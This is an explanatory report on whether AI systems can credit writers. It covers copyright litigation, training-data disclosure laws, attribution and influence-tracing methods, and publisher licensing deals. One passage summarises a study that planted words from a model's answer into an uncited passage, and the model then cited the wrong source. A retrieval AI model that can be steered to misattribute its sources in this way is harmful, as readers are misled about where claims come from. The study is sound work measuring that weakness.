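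In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled mainly for GEMA. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data, and the judges thought the texts too long and complex for ChatGPT to have reproduced them by chance. They held that a model which has memorized a text contains a copy of it, and that ChatGPT's answers were further copies, for which OpenAI, not the user, was responsible. EU law lets developers copy works to analyse them, but the judges held that this exception doesn't cover keeping the works inside a model. OpenAI appealed.

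A week earlier, the High Court in London had said in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image generator isn't an infringing copy if it stores no copies of the works it learned from. The two courts may disagree less about the law than about the facts. The experiments on extracting books suggest that whether a model stores a copy varies from one text to the next, so a judge could agree with the Munich court that a model can contain a copy, and find that it contains one of *1984* but not of *Sandman Slim*.

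GEMA's win, if it stands, would bring lyricists money and stop unlicensed copies, but it wouldn't bring them credit. GEMA manages their economic rights, while each lyricist keeps the right to be named. The one claim in the case that came close to the issue of credit was that ChatGPT had violated the writers' personality rights by attributing garbled versions of their lyrics to them, and the court rejected it.

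The EU Court of Justice can't do much to get writers credited either. In 2025 a Hungarian court sent it questions in *Like Company v. Google*, a news publisher's case about answers from Google's chatbot. The Hungarian judges asked whether Google copies articles when it trains on them, and whether it communicates them to the public when an answer repeats part of the text. None concerned naming the reporter, and the main EU copyright directive leaves moral rights to each country.

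### Copyright cases about training

*Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a map of American litigation from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, showed 139 copyright suits against AI companies by the end of August 2026. Most depend on whether training is fair use. Judges weigh four factors, and the two that have mattered most are whether the new use has a different purpose from the original and whether it harms the original's market.

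| Case | Who sued | Position in early December 2026 | What a win brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Book authors | Settled, with final approval in July 2026 | About $3,000 a book |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Book authors | Meta won on fair use in 2025, and other issues remained for trial | Damages |
| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* | The owner of Westlaw, a legal database | An appeal court rejected fair use in September 2026 | Damages |
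| *In re OpenAI* | Authors and newspapers | Awaiting a ruling on fair use | Damages, and possibly limits on use |

#### *Bartz*

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train Claude on books, including printed ones that it had bought and scanned. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of pirated books to build a permanent library, and he held that this was not fair use. The law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each registered work, so with about 480,000 eligible books, the total could have been between $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book before legal fees. Authors often have to share that money with their publishers.

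Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files, though not the models. The settlement covers only past conduct, so it doesn't require Claude to credit writers in its answers. Venn's self-published book on ferries would have qualified for the list only if it was in the pirated collections and she had registered it in time with the US Copyright Office. Her blog could not have qualified.

#### *Kadrey* and market dilution

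Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta in a suit by Richard Kadrey and other authors, but his reasoning encouraged the next group of authors to sue. He thought that Meta's model Llama could harm writers without repeating their sentences. One new thriller hardly affects the sales of an older one, but a model can produce millions, which together may take enough sales to weaken the incentive to write. The U.S. Copyright Office had accepted a similar argument a month earlier. Meta won because the authors had offered almost no evidence of such harm. Contreras (2026), a law professor's summary of the cases, attributes the outcome to "poor lawyering".

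Geddes considers this a dangerous change in the law. Since the mid-nineteenth century, American courts have asked whether a new work takes a substantial amount of an older work's protected expression. She says that under Chhabria's approach it would be enough for the new work to compete with the old one, a standard she calls "substitutive similarity". Applied widely, it could threaten a human novelist who writes in a crowded genre and copies nobody.

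That last step needs more support than Geddes gives it. Meta had already copied the authors' books in full to train Llama, and Chhabria was deciding whether to excuse those copies. A novelist who learns from books she bought needs no such excuse. Geddes has a better point about where the reasoning could lead, since judges may be tempted to use it in cases where the copying is less clear.

Authors now have more evidence of market dilution than Kadrey's lawyers offered. For example, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue per self-published novel fell, though they can't rule out other causes. But a win on dilution would have little to do with credit.

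#### *ROSS*

ROSS Intelligence, which has since closed, used Westlaw's short summaries of court rulings to train a rival legal search tool. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect people to test the ruling's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

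The facts were unusually bad for ROSS, which used Westlaw's text to build a direct competitor to Westlaw. A chatbot that answers questions about ferries doesn't compete as directly with most of its training text, though it may compete with a blog about ferries. The case also shows that a copyright victory may not bring writers credit. Westlaw's staff editors wrote the summaries without bylines, and Thomson Reuters won because it owns the copyright in them.

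#### The OpenAI cases

The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a dozen such cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The companies argue that their models learn from the works without reproducing them. The publishers answer that the companies copied without a licence and now sell competing products.

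The best short case for the companies is Sag's (2026) *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, which argues that training is highly transformative and that courts should judge it by what models produce in realistic use. Sag thinks that licensing text on the scale of the internet is impossible, and that existing licences don't prove a wider market exists, because companies often buy them to get access or avoid a lawsuit. He also argues that dilution is a speculative harm to writers as a group, which fits badly with copyright as an individual right.

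The argument from realistic use is stronger for general chatbots, which rarely produce long copies, than for models fine-tuned on one author. His doubt about licensing is sound for millions of blogs like Venn's, but much less so for a few hundred publishers.

A ruling for the writers wouldn't require OpenAI to name anyone. It would give copyright owners something to bargain with, and some have already bargained for credit. Geddes cites the *Financial Times*, whose deal with OpenAI provides for ChatGPT's summaries to link to its site. But the *Times* or a book publisher would do the bargaining, and may prefer money or credit for itself to credit for the reporter or novelist. Few independent writers have the power to negotiate.

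### Lists of what a model trained on

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data, mainly to help copyright owners enforce their rights. For example, owners can use the summary to help check whether a developer respected a request not to use their work.

The European Commission's template for the summary, published in July 2025, requires a developer to name its large public datasets and describe its licensed ones in general terms. For pages collected from the web, the developer must list the top 10% of website addresses, ranked by how much text it took from each. Venn's blog, with a few hundred posts, would almost certainly not be listed. Even if it were, the entry would give the site's address but not her name, and a reader who had just been told about the ferryman would have no reason to look there.

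Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a summary of their datasets, including whether the datasets contain copyrighted material. The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, a 2024 bill in Congress that didn't become law, would have required developers to send the Register of Copyrights a summary of the copyrighted works they used.

More detail would not solve the problem. Geddes points out that checking even the title, author and date of billions of items scraped from the web would take enormous effort. Open-source licences already require notices that credit programmers, but the files containing them can run to tens of thousands of pages, so employers no longer learn much about a programmer from seeing her name in one. A full list of training data could help Venn prove that a company had used her blog, but it wouldn't bring her readers.

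### Proposals for a right to credit in AI

Geddes proposes that Congress create a right to credit that applies only to AI. She begins with Kim Jung Gi, a Korean illustrator. After his death, someone trained an image model on his drawings so that anyone could make pictures in his style. Geddes argues that Kim had an interest in not appearing to be the author of pictures he never drew, and in having people know that the model learned from his work. Under her proposal, each output would carry a notice that the model was trained on Kim's work and that he didn't endorse the result. A novelist whose books were used to fine-tune a model could want the same notice.

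She tests the idea by imagining that Kim's assistant, after years of watching him, paints in his style by hand. Most people wouldn't say the assistant must credit him on every picture, so it is hard to explain why a machine's owner should. Geddes doesn't rely on the machine being a worse kind of imitator. She asks developers only to state which works they trained on, which they can know. A duty to credit every influence would require judges to settle questions that have no clear answer, such as how much country music owes to African American musicians.

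The notice works well for a model built on one person's work and badly for a general chatbot. Geddes considers requiring credit only above some threshold, such as half the training data. She takes the idea from the Writers Guild of America, which credits the first writer of an original screenplay if that writer contributed more than 33% of the final script. But a novelist's ten books come to about 1.3 million tokens, less than a ten-millionth of the more than 15 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 3. Even if a model were fine-tuned only on those books, they would pass the threshold only if the law ignored the model's earlier training data.

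Geddes herself gives the best argument against the threshold. Claude once explained to her the theory of contextual integrity, an influential account of privacy, without naming the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who devised it. Nissenbaum's writing is a tiny share of the training data, but the answer depended on it completely. Geddes therefore prefers credit tied to each output, though she accepts that developers can't yet reliably trace an answer to the texts it drew on. She also admits that a program can easily strip a notice from a file's metadata, and that notices wouldn't stop imitations from devaluing a famous style. Everyone already knew the style was Studio Ghibli's when ChatGPT's users flooded the internet with imitations of the Japanese animation company's work in 2025.

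Other scholars would have judges count proper credit in a defendant's favour when deciding fair use. American courts have occasionally done something like this. In one case the Second Circuit noted that a defendant had credited the writer he quoted, and took it as a sign that he wasn't trying to replace her book. The proposal would give AI companies a reason to name their sources without a new law. Geddes objects that it would help only when an output is similar enough to a work to infringe copyright. An answer that restated Venn's argument about the ferry company in new words would still not infringe, with or without credit.

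None of these proposals deals separately with retrieval, where a duty to credit writers would be easiest to draft. When a system fetches Venn's post and uses it, the developer has the address and usually the byline, so a law could require the answer to show both without anyone measuring influence or setting a threshold. The British rules for Google come closest, but they call for clear attribution of a publisher's material and don't mention the writer. Judges would still have to decide when an answer has used a page, and the law would need to cover cases where the page is the travel site's copy.

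## Can an AI output be traced to the works behind it?

A law could require AI companies to credit writers in every answer only if the companies could find out whose work each answer draws on. An answer can draw on a text in two senses. The text may support or resemble the answer, as any page that dates the last Orrin ferry to 1911 supports a chatbot's answer giving that year. Or the text may have caused the answer, meaning the model would have written something else without it.

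The text that most influenced an AI's answer and the text that supports it can be by different people. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 8 billion weights on 160 billion tokens of web text. When prompted for the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. The passage that their method rated most influential was a biography of Alemayehu Mariam, a political scientist in California. The model had probably inferred an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian first name. Someone who had published Shumye's obituary would be the right person to cite, but might have contributed almost nothing to the answer.

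The researchers compared their influence method with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a page by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 put a passage stating the fact among its top ten for 84.5% of 5,415 facts, compared with 51.5% for the influence method. But when the researchers trained the model for one more step on a passage from each top ten, the influence method's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, and BM25's by 0.83.

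A reader checking a claim in an AI output needs a text that supports it, but a writer who wants a share of the money for her contribution has to show that her work helped cause the output. If only one person has published the information, as with Marta Venn and the ferryman's log, the supporting text and the work that influenced the output should both be hers.

### Asking the model

The easiest way to look for a source is to ask the chatbot where it learned something. Creative Commons explains in its March briefing that a model doesn't go back to its training data after training, so a chatbot without a search tool can't look up the answer. It predicts a likely reply, as it does for any other prompt. For the ferryman's log, that might be "J. Harrow, 'The Last Ferrymen of the Orrin', *Journal of Local History*, 1987".

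Every part of this invented reference follows a pattern. Articles about ferries have titles like that, local historians publish in journals with names like that, and many references give a year from the 1980s. The model has learned what a reference looks like, and it can produce one whether or not the article exists. This probably explains many of the medical references that Topaz and colleagues couldn't find. The same process produces a correct reference when the training data repeat a particular title and author often enough.

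Even if a model cites a real work, the citation doesn't show where the model learned the fact. It might have learned the title from a bibliography and the fact from a blog.

### Citing pages that the system has fetched

Output can be easier to trace when the system searches the web before it answers. Each fetched passage can carry an ID that the model repeats beside a claim, as with Claude's footnotes. Software can check that the ID belongs to a page the system fetched, so the reader at least reaches a real page.

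The model predicts a cited page's ID in the same way it predicts any other word, and it can pick the wrong one. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if the page supports the claim, and faithful if the answer also depended on the page. Xu and colleagues checked only the correctness of citations in Google's AI Overviews, while Abbas and colleagues tested faithfulness with their changed-date test.

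Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether a model cites the right passage out of several. They gave a 7-billion-weight model a question and five passages, and told it to end every sentence with one citation. Then they copied four words from one of its sentences, pasted them at the end of a passage it hadn't cited, and asked the question again.

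In one case, the researchers asked the model who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited his biography. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the biography was still in the prompt.

On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage for 14.8%, 14.0% and 9.1% of the claims. On a fourth set, based on other web pages, it moved for 2.9%. Three models trained further as search agents, with rewards for correct answers, did no better, and one did slightly worse, so such rewards apparently don't teach a model to cite the page it used.

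These figures show how easily a citation can be moved. Misplaced citations could be less common in ordinary use, since nobody usually plants a model's own words in the wrong page. The model tested was also small. Still, even without planted text, a model could easily cite the travel site that copied Venn's post instead of Venn, because the site contains most of the words that an answer about the ferryman would use.

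#### Removing one page at a time

To find out which pages an answer depends on, a system can remove each page in turn, run the question again and see whether the answer changes. This takes five extra runs for five pages, but testing individual passages could take hundreds for a single answer, as Creative Commons notes in *Attribution in the Age of AI*, published with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

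The article describes two ways to reduce the number of model runs. AttriBoT removes large blocks of text first, then tests the passages within the blocks that matter. If one passage out of 64 is responsible, testing eight blocks of eight and then the eight passages in the right block takes 16 runs instead of 64. ContextCite removes random sets of passages and uses the results to predict how much each passage matters. Both methods are affordable for a court case or an audit, but a company would hesitate to pay for 16 extra runs on every question.

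### Searching the training data for the same words

If the system fetched nothing, the source has to be somewhere in the training data. For one family of models, anybody can search those data in a few seconds. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes everything that it used to train its OLMo models, and in 2025 it released a tool that compares their answers with it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

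1. The tool finds the longest runs of words in the answer that also occur somewhere in the training data. A run may not continue past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most distinctive runs, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To rank them, it multiplies together how common each token in a run is, so that long runs of rare words come first.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each run. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random.
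4. It merges runs that overlap, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by BM25, using the question and answer together as the query, and highlights the matches on the screen.

The training data for the largest OLMo model contain 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, far too much to read through for each answer. The tool therefore uses an index that lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To look up "nobody told the ferryman", it opens the list in the middle, checks whether the phrase comes before or after that point, and discards the half that can't contain it. It then repeats this with the remaining half. About 40 steps are enough to search trillions of entries.

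The search took an average of 4.46 seconds for an answer of 458 tokens. It ran on an ordinary rented server with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of disk space. An AI company that spends many millions of dollars training models could easily afford to run the same kind of search on its own data.

Finding matching text doesn't always identify the person who first wrote it. If the forty travel sites copied Venn's sentence, it would appear in 41 documents, and a random ten of them would include her blog about 24% of the time. In one of the researchers' examples, an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien containing the phrase "I'm going on an adventure". The tool matched the phrase to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits, but many people know the line from the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, and the fan may have taken it from there. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat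 the matched documents as causes of the answer, or even as citations for it.

The tool fails almost completely on paraphrased text. The close paraphrase of Venn's post in the first section, which began "When the service ended in 1911 no one informed the ferryman", shares no more than two consecutive words with her original, and phrases such as "the ferryman" or "in 1911" occur in countless documents. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of this weakness on computer code. When the researchers renamed the variables, each new name interrupted the match. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but on those longer than 15 it scored 30 to 45 points lower on a measure of how high the true source ranked.

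### Estimating what a text contributed

Word matching can't find a cause that left no words behind, such as the biography of the wrong Alemayehu. The ideal test would be to train the model again without a particular text:

effect of a text = probability of the answer with the text − probability of the answer without it

If a model answers "1911" 90% of the time, and an otherwise identical model trained without Venn's post does so 30% of the time, her post has an effect of 60 percentage points. Testing every document in OLMo's training data this way would require training 3.2 billion more models. Exact retraining is intractable in most practical settings, according to *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), so researchers estimate the effect instead.

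They start from the changes that training makes to the weights. For any text, software can calculate which way the text pushes each weight and how hard. This list of pushes is the text's gradient. If Venn's post pushes the weights in the same direction as the answer about the ferry, training on her post made that answer more likely. The estimate, up to a constant, is:

influence of a text on an answer ≈ answer's gradient × correction × text's gradient

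*I*(*z*, *q*) ≈ *g*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

Here *z* is the training text, *q* is the answer and *g* is a gradient. *H*, the Hessian, measures how sharply the model's error across all its training data rises when the weights change. The formula uses its inverse, *H*⁻¹, as a correction because removing one text hardly changes a weight if changing that weight would sharply increase the error on the rest of the data.

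Take a model with only two weights. The answer about the ferry pushes them by 2 and 1, Venn's post by 1 and 1, and a soup recipe by −1 and 2. The other training data hold the first weight twice as firmly as the second, so the correction halves its contribution:

- Venn's post: (2 × ½ × 1) + (1 × 1 × 1) = 2
- Soup recipe: (2 × ½ × −1) + (1 × 1 × 2) = 1

Without the correction, the scores would have been 3 and 0, so the gap between the ferry and the soup depends a good deal on getting *H* right. *H* has four entries for two weights, but for a model with 3 trillion weights, the size Creative Commons gives for many current models, it would have 9 × 10²⁴, too many for any computer to store. Every practical method replaces *H* with something much smaller, and these methods often give different results for the same text.

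Even the simplified versions need a lot of storage and computation. Chang and colleagues used 87 terabytes to store a compressed gradient for each of 365 million passages. At the same rate, OLMo's training data would need about 2,500 terabytes, roughly sixty times the disk space that OLMoTrace uses. The developer must also compute a gradient for every text once, which can take a substantial fraction of the computation used in the original training.

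Tracing is becoming faster and needs less storage. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compressed the gradients further and scored 1,000 answers from a model with 70 billion weights in 222 seconds using 334 gigabytes of storage, compared with 1,088 seconds and 1,815 gigabytes for an earlier method. But the search covered only 3.8 million texts used for fine-tuning. A blog like Venn's would normally be in the much larger collection from which a model first learns.

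### When two writers published the same fact

Another difficulty lies in the question itself, so better computers wouldn't remove it. Suppose Venn and a second historian, Ines Calder, each published the date of the last ferry, and a model needs to see the date only once to learn it.

| Texts in the training data | Probability that the model answers "1911" |
|---|---|
| Venn's and Calder's | 90% |
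| Venn's only | 90% |
| Calder's only | 90% |
| Neither | 10% |

Removing only Venn's text leaves the probability at 90%, so her score is zero. Calder's score is zero for the same reason. Removing both texts lowers the probability from 90% to 10%. The two historians are together responsible for nearly all of the model's knowledge, yet neither gets any credit.

The zeros are accurate, because removing either historian's text alone wouldn't have changed the answer, but they are a poor basis for credit. A student who used two books for an essay should cite both, even if either would have been enough. Shapley values, which use an averaging formula to divide joint gains, would give each historian 40 points, but calculating them requires results for many combinations of texts.

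A work can score zero for influence if removing it from the training data wouldn't change the output, and copying makes that score more misleading. If forty sites have copied a writer's post, removing the original would make no difference, although none of the copies would exist without it. To see that the original came first, a developer needs publication dates, which can't be calculated from the model's weights.

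In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much repetition harms the estimates. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught the model each fact. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, fewer than 10% of its top 50 were right. EK-FAC, a more exact method that needs more computation, fell from 70% to 45%.

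Part of the trouble is that a model that already expects a word learns little from seeing it again. Yu and colleagues express this as:

gradient used in training = (1 − *p*) × gradient of the log-odds

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the word in the training text, and the gradient of the log-odds doesn't fade as the model becomes sure. At *p* = 50% half of it remains, and at 99% only a hundredth. Fifty documents probably make the model so sure of a fact that each of them leaves only a faint trace.

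Yu and colleagues dropped the factor (1 − *p*) and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, this raised the share of right documents found by a simple method from 1% to 100%. Across six methods, the average gains ranged from 35 to 72 points. These gains are large, but the facts were easy to look up, since BM25 did well throughout by matching the invented names. Even when the changed method finds all fifty documents, it doesn't show which writer was first or how to divide the credit between them. Yu and colleagues advise caution in using such scores to assign credit.

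### Do the estimates match real retraining?

A few researchers have tested the estimates by removing texts and training again. Li and colleagues did this with a small model and 1,024 training texts. They removed 50 texts, one at a time, and repeated each comparison 50 times because training twice on the same data never gives exactly the same result. They then compared their estimated ranking of the texts with the ranking by real effect. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, the average was 0.40. That is clearly better than chance, but basing writers' payments on the estimated ranking would often be unfair.

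Influence estimates do better at finding groups of texts that matter. When Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents for a set of real facts and retrained the model, accuracy fell by 8% with rankings from the standard version of TRAK and by 40% with rankings from the corrected version. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing texts or giving them more weight.

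In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of whether the scores lead to the right text. They trained one model on Wikipedia and a second on Wikipedia without the sentences most likely to be the source of the facts the first model had learned. For "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", they removed every sentence that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland. For rarer names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the pair. On a multiple-choice test of 3,221 facts, the first model scored 20.5% and the second scored 17.3%.

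The number of correct answers fell only slightly, partly because of how the test worked. With "Warsaw" gone from so many sentences, for example, the second model was less likely to choose it wrongly as another country's capital, so it got some new answers right. But the first model had learned about 660 facts, and the second lost only 261 of them. For most of the others, the sentences that stated the fact weren't necessary, and no particular writer, including the people who wrote those sentences, caused the right answer.

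Sindlinger and colleagues then checked the 261 facts that did depend on the removed sentences. Even for these facts, which should have been easy cases, at most 26% of the ten texts with the highest influence scores were sentences about both halves of the fact. The figure was 35% in a model trained on a different collection. Many of the other texts mentioned only one half, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The methods did far better on some grammatical patterns, where up to 86% of the top texts contained the pattern. The researchers warn that using such scores to pay creators could lead to "unfair compensation".

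Their models were tiny by current standards, and it isn't clear what would happen in larger ones. Chang and colleagues found that as models grow, the influential passages more often state the fact, which would help writers like Venn. But the July article from Creative Commons and OpenMined summarises research in which estimates of influence quickly become unreliable as models grow. Both findings can be true, because a larger model may depend more on the people who reported something even as it becomes harder to prove who they were.

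### Is missing credit built into the technology?

In January 2024 the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot told Canadian MPs that it was "currently impossible, technically speaking" to trace a model's prediction to the data behind it (openparliament.ca, 2024). A study published by the European Parliament (2025) describes text generation as "sampling without traceability". OpenMined compares training to "a giant blender", which mixes a writer's work with everyone else's until nobody can separate it. If that is right, a chatbot cannot identify which writers to credit for a given output.

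In their July article, Jack Hardinges of Creative Commons and Irina Bejan of OpenMined reject the idea that missing credit is an inevitable side effect of how AI works. They point out that most AI systems no longer rely on training alone, and that systems that fetch pages can link to them. They add that researchers are improving the methods for finding what caused an output, and that regulators and customers increasingly expect sources. But they concede that estimates of which training texts influenced an output are unreliable, and that even a correctly identified text is unlikely to come with its author's name.

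The two sides mostly describe different ways that writing gets into an answer. Hardinges and Bejan are plainly right about pages the AI fetches. Papernot's statement is still close to the truth, nearly three years later, when it comes to identifying which training data influenced an answer, and Wührl and colleagues also call that problem largely unsolved.

Long passages copied from training data are an intermediate case. Nobody has to prove influence to credit a paragraph that matches Venn's word for word, and OLMoTrace shows that a developer could search its own training data for such matches in seconds. The main obstacles are commercial and legal. Liu, Blanton and colleagues observe that their tool makes copyrighted material in the training data easier to find, and a company that authors are suing has little reason to build such a tool.

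Developers could also design new models with credit in mind. Liu, Blanton and colleagues mention work by Khalifa and colleagues, who trained models to cite documents from their own training data, though this can't help with a finished model. A more modest step would be to keep each author's name in a file separate from the training text, linked to her work by a number. The name could then be looked up when a search found a match, and the model wouldn't learn to imitate her on request, as the one trained on Icelandic books did.

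OpenMined would go further by having publishers keep their texts and let AI systems query them live, so that every use leaves a record. It argues in *Why Blocking, Licensing & Pay-to-Access Are Insufficient* that writers lose control and attribution as soon as a company copies their work to its own servers. Live querying would suit a newspaper with a well-organised archive better than a blogger, who would need somebody to run the service for her. It also wouldn't remove Venn's story from models that have already learned it.

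With the tools that exist now, the prospects for each kind of reuse are:

| What the answer reuses | Fetched page | Training data, by word matching | Training data, by influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copied paragraph | Can credit the writer, if the system shows the byline | Can find the text where the developer searches its data, but may find a copy first | Unnecessary |
| A close paraphrase | Can credit the writer, with some risk of citing the wrong page | Finds only leftover phrases | Not reliable enough |
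| A fact or argument | Same as for a paraphrase | Seldom works | Often finds texts that don't state the fact |
| A style | Can't show which texts shaped it | Doesn't work | Untested in these studies |

The notice that Geddes proposes would remove the need to trace an output's style to its source, at least where a developer has fine-tuned a model on one novelist's books.

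## What do licences pay, and does the money reach writers?

An AI company can agree a price for writing before using it, so it can pay without knowing which answers draw on the text. Publishers have signed dozens of such agreements since 2023. Writers are seldom parties to them, and whether they get any of the money usually depends on their contracts with their publishers, often signed years before anyone thought of selling books to train chatbots.

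### What an AI company buys

A developer needs a text only once for training, and the model keeps what it learned even after the licence expires. A search tool needs the text again whenever somebody asks about the subject. Some agreements also let a company display extracts, such as a quoted sentence above a link. The company may pay a fixed sum for a few years or a price for each page it fetches.

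Suppose Marta Venn charges one cent a page and her blog has 300 posts. A developer that collects the whole blog for training pays her $3. A search tool that fetches the ferryman's post again for each of 2,000 readers pays her $20. If the tool is allowed to keep a copy, it pays only one cent, so the rule about storing pages can matter more to her than the price.

Recent deals focus less on training. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports a count by Rob Kelly, who once ran a magazine company's licensing business. The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. Kelly now finds that training is the main focus of 40% to 50% of deals, and that retrieval is catching up.

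A system that fetches a page can link to it, which helps with credit. The Axios, *Washington Post* and *Guardian* deals with OpenAI all provide for attribution or links in ChatGPT's answers, according to Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker kept by a public relations agency. Village Media, a Canadian publisher, gets citations in ChatGPT along with funding, software credits and technical support, but nobody has reported a cash figure. These terms credit the publication. A reporter benefits if ChatGPT also shows her byline, or if readers click through and see it.

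### Books: $2,500 for the author

In November 2024 HarperCollins became the first of the five biggest trade publishers to license books for AI training. Publishers Weekly (2024) reported that an unnamed company, which Bloomberg identified as Microsoft, would pay $5,000 per title for selected older non-fiction books. Authors who opted in would get $2,500 per title and HarperCollins would keep the rest. The payment wouldn't count against royalties.

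The licence lasts three years, so the author earns about $833 a year. For a 100,000-word book, she gets 2.5 cents a word over the full term. The company promised to limit word-for-word reproduction and not to train on pirated material, but none of the reported terms requires it to name an author.

HarperCollins authors who agreed to license their books get more than many authors whose books Anthropic took from pirate sites. *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) reports that the Anthropic settlement pays about $3,100 a title, so an author who splits that equally with her publisher gets $1,550.

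Literary agents objected to several of the terms. Robert Gottlieb of Trident Media Group couldn't imagine advising an author to sign without knowing who the buyer was. He also doubted that the three-year limit meant much, because nobody can untrain a model when the licence runs out. His doubt is well founded for models trained during those three years, but the limit should stop the company from training later models on the book.

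The Association of American Literary Agents questioned the publisher's half. It reminded agents that an early royalty on e-books had quickly become the industry standard, and asked what a publisher deserves for administering a licence. A publisher that edits, prints and sells a book takes risks that might justify a large share, but sending an existing file to a technology company involves much less work, so half looks generous. Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, also had qualms about the split, but she welcomed the opt-in because it treats the right to license AI use as belonging to the author. In Authors Guild FAQs on AI licensing, the Guild says that authors should have the final say even where the publisher owns the rights.

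Bloomsbury made a smaller offer in August 2025. *Bloomsbury Explores AI Licensing* (Hershberger, 2025) reports that the publisher proposed a 20% royalty and invited authors of academic and professional books to opt in before it had finalised a deal with any technology company. If Bloomsbury received the same $5,000 a title and paid the royalty on all of it, the author would get $1,000.

Google has licensed books for a different use through Expert Intelligence, launched in August, which lets readers ask a chatbot about a particular book (Cader, 2026, *Google Launches Licensed Version of Applying AI to Individual eBooks*). Penguin Random House, Macmillan and Bloomsbury are among the publishers taking part, according to Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026), which quotes Publishers Weekly. This largely solves the problem of credit, because the reader has chosen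 the book and knows who wrote it.

#### The price of a paper copy

A developer who doesn't want to pay $5,000 may be able to buy a printed copy and scan it instead, as Judge Alsup allowed in the Anthropic case. Apple expanded a scanning project after working out that buying and digitising books cost less than licensing e-books, according to court documents cited in The Bookseller's *Apple accused of scanning physical books for AI training*. Meta looked into licensing fiction and textbooks in early 2023 but stopped that April, Hershberger (2025) writes in a report on depositions in the authors' case against the company.

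If other courts agree with Alsup, a licence for training will have to offer something that a paper copy doesn't, such as a clean file, protection from lawsuits or permission to show extracts. Rasenberger told Publishers Weekly that the Guild wanted AI use to fall under licensing and not fair use, and the price of a book licence depends heavily on whether judges agree.

### News: large sums, mostly for large publishers

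News publishers have signed the biggest deals. Everything-PR's tracker, updated in late November 2026, collects these reported figures:

| Publisher and AI company | Signed | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years |
| News Corp and Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
| *New York Times* and Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year |
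| Axel Springer and OpenAI | December 2023 | About $13 million a year for three years |
| *Financial Times* and OpenAI | April 2024 | $5–10 million a year |
| Indian Express Group and OpenAI | September 2026 | About $3 million a year |

The companies have confirmed few of these sums, and only about one deal in five on the list has a figure. An average would mostly reflect deals with the largest publishers. Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026) cites a 2024 report that OpenAI was offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year to train on their work. That range is probably closer to what an ordinary newspaper could expect.

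For a newspaper that publishes 50,000 articles a year, such an offer would come to between $20 and $100 an article, and less if it also covered the archive. Press Gazette reports that the Japanese newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* is suing Perplexity for ¥16,500 (about £83) for each of 119,467 articles that it says Perplexity copied in five months of 2025, plus lost advertising. No court has accepted this claim, but the amount per article is near the top of the range that OpenAI's offer would imply.

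#### Do journalists get a share?

The licence terms that Everything-PR lists all describe payments to publishers, not writers. In Britain and the United States, an employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff write, so a staff reporter has no automatic claim to licence fees. A freelancer has a claim only if she kept the relevant rights, and many publishers ask freelancers to sign them over.

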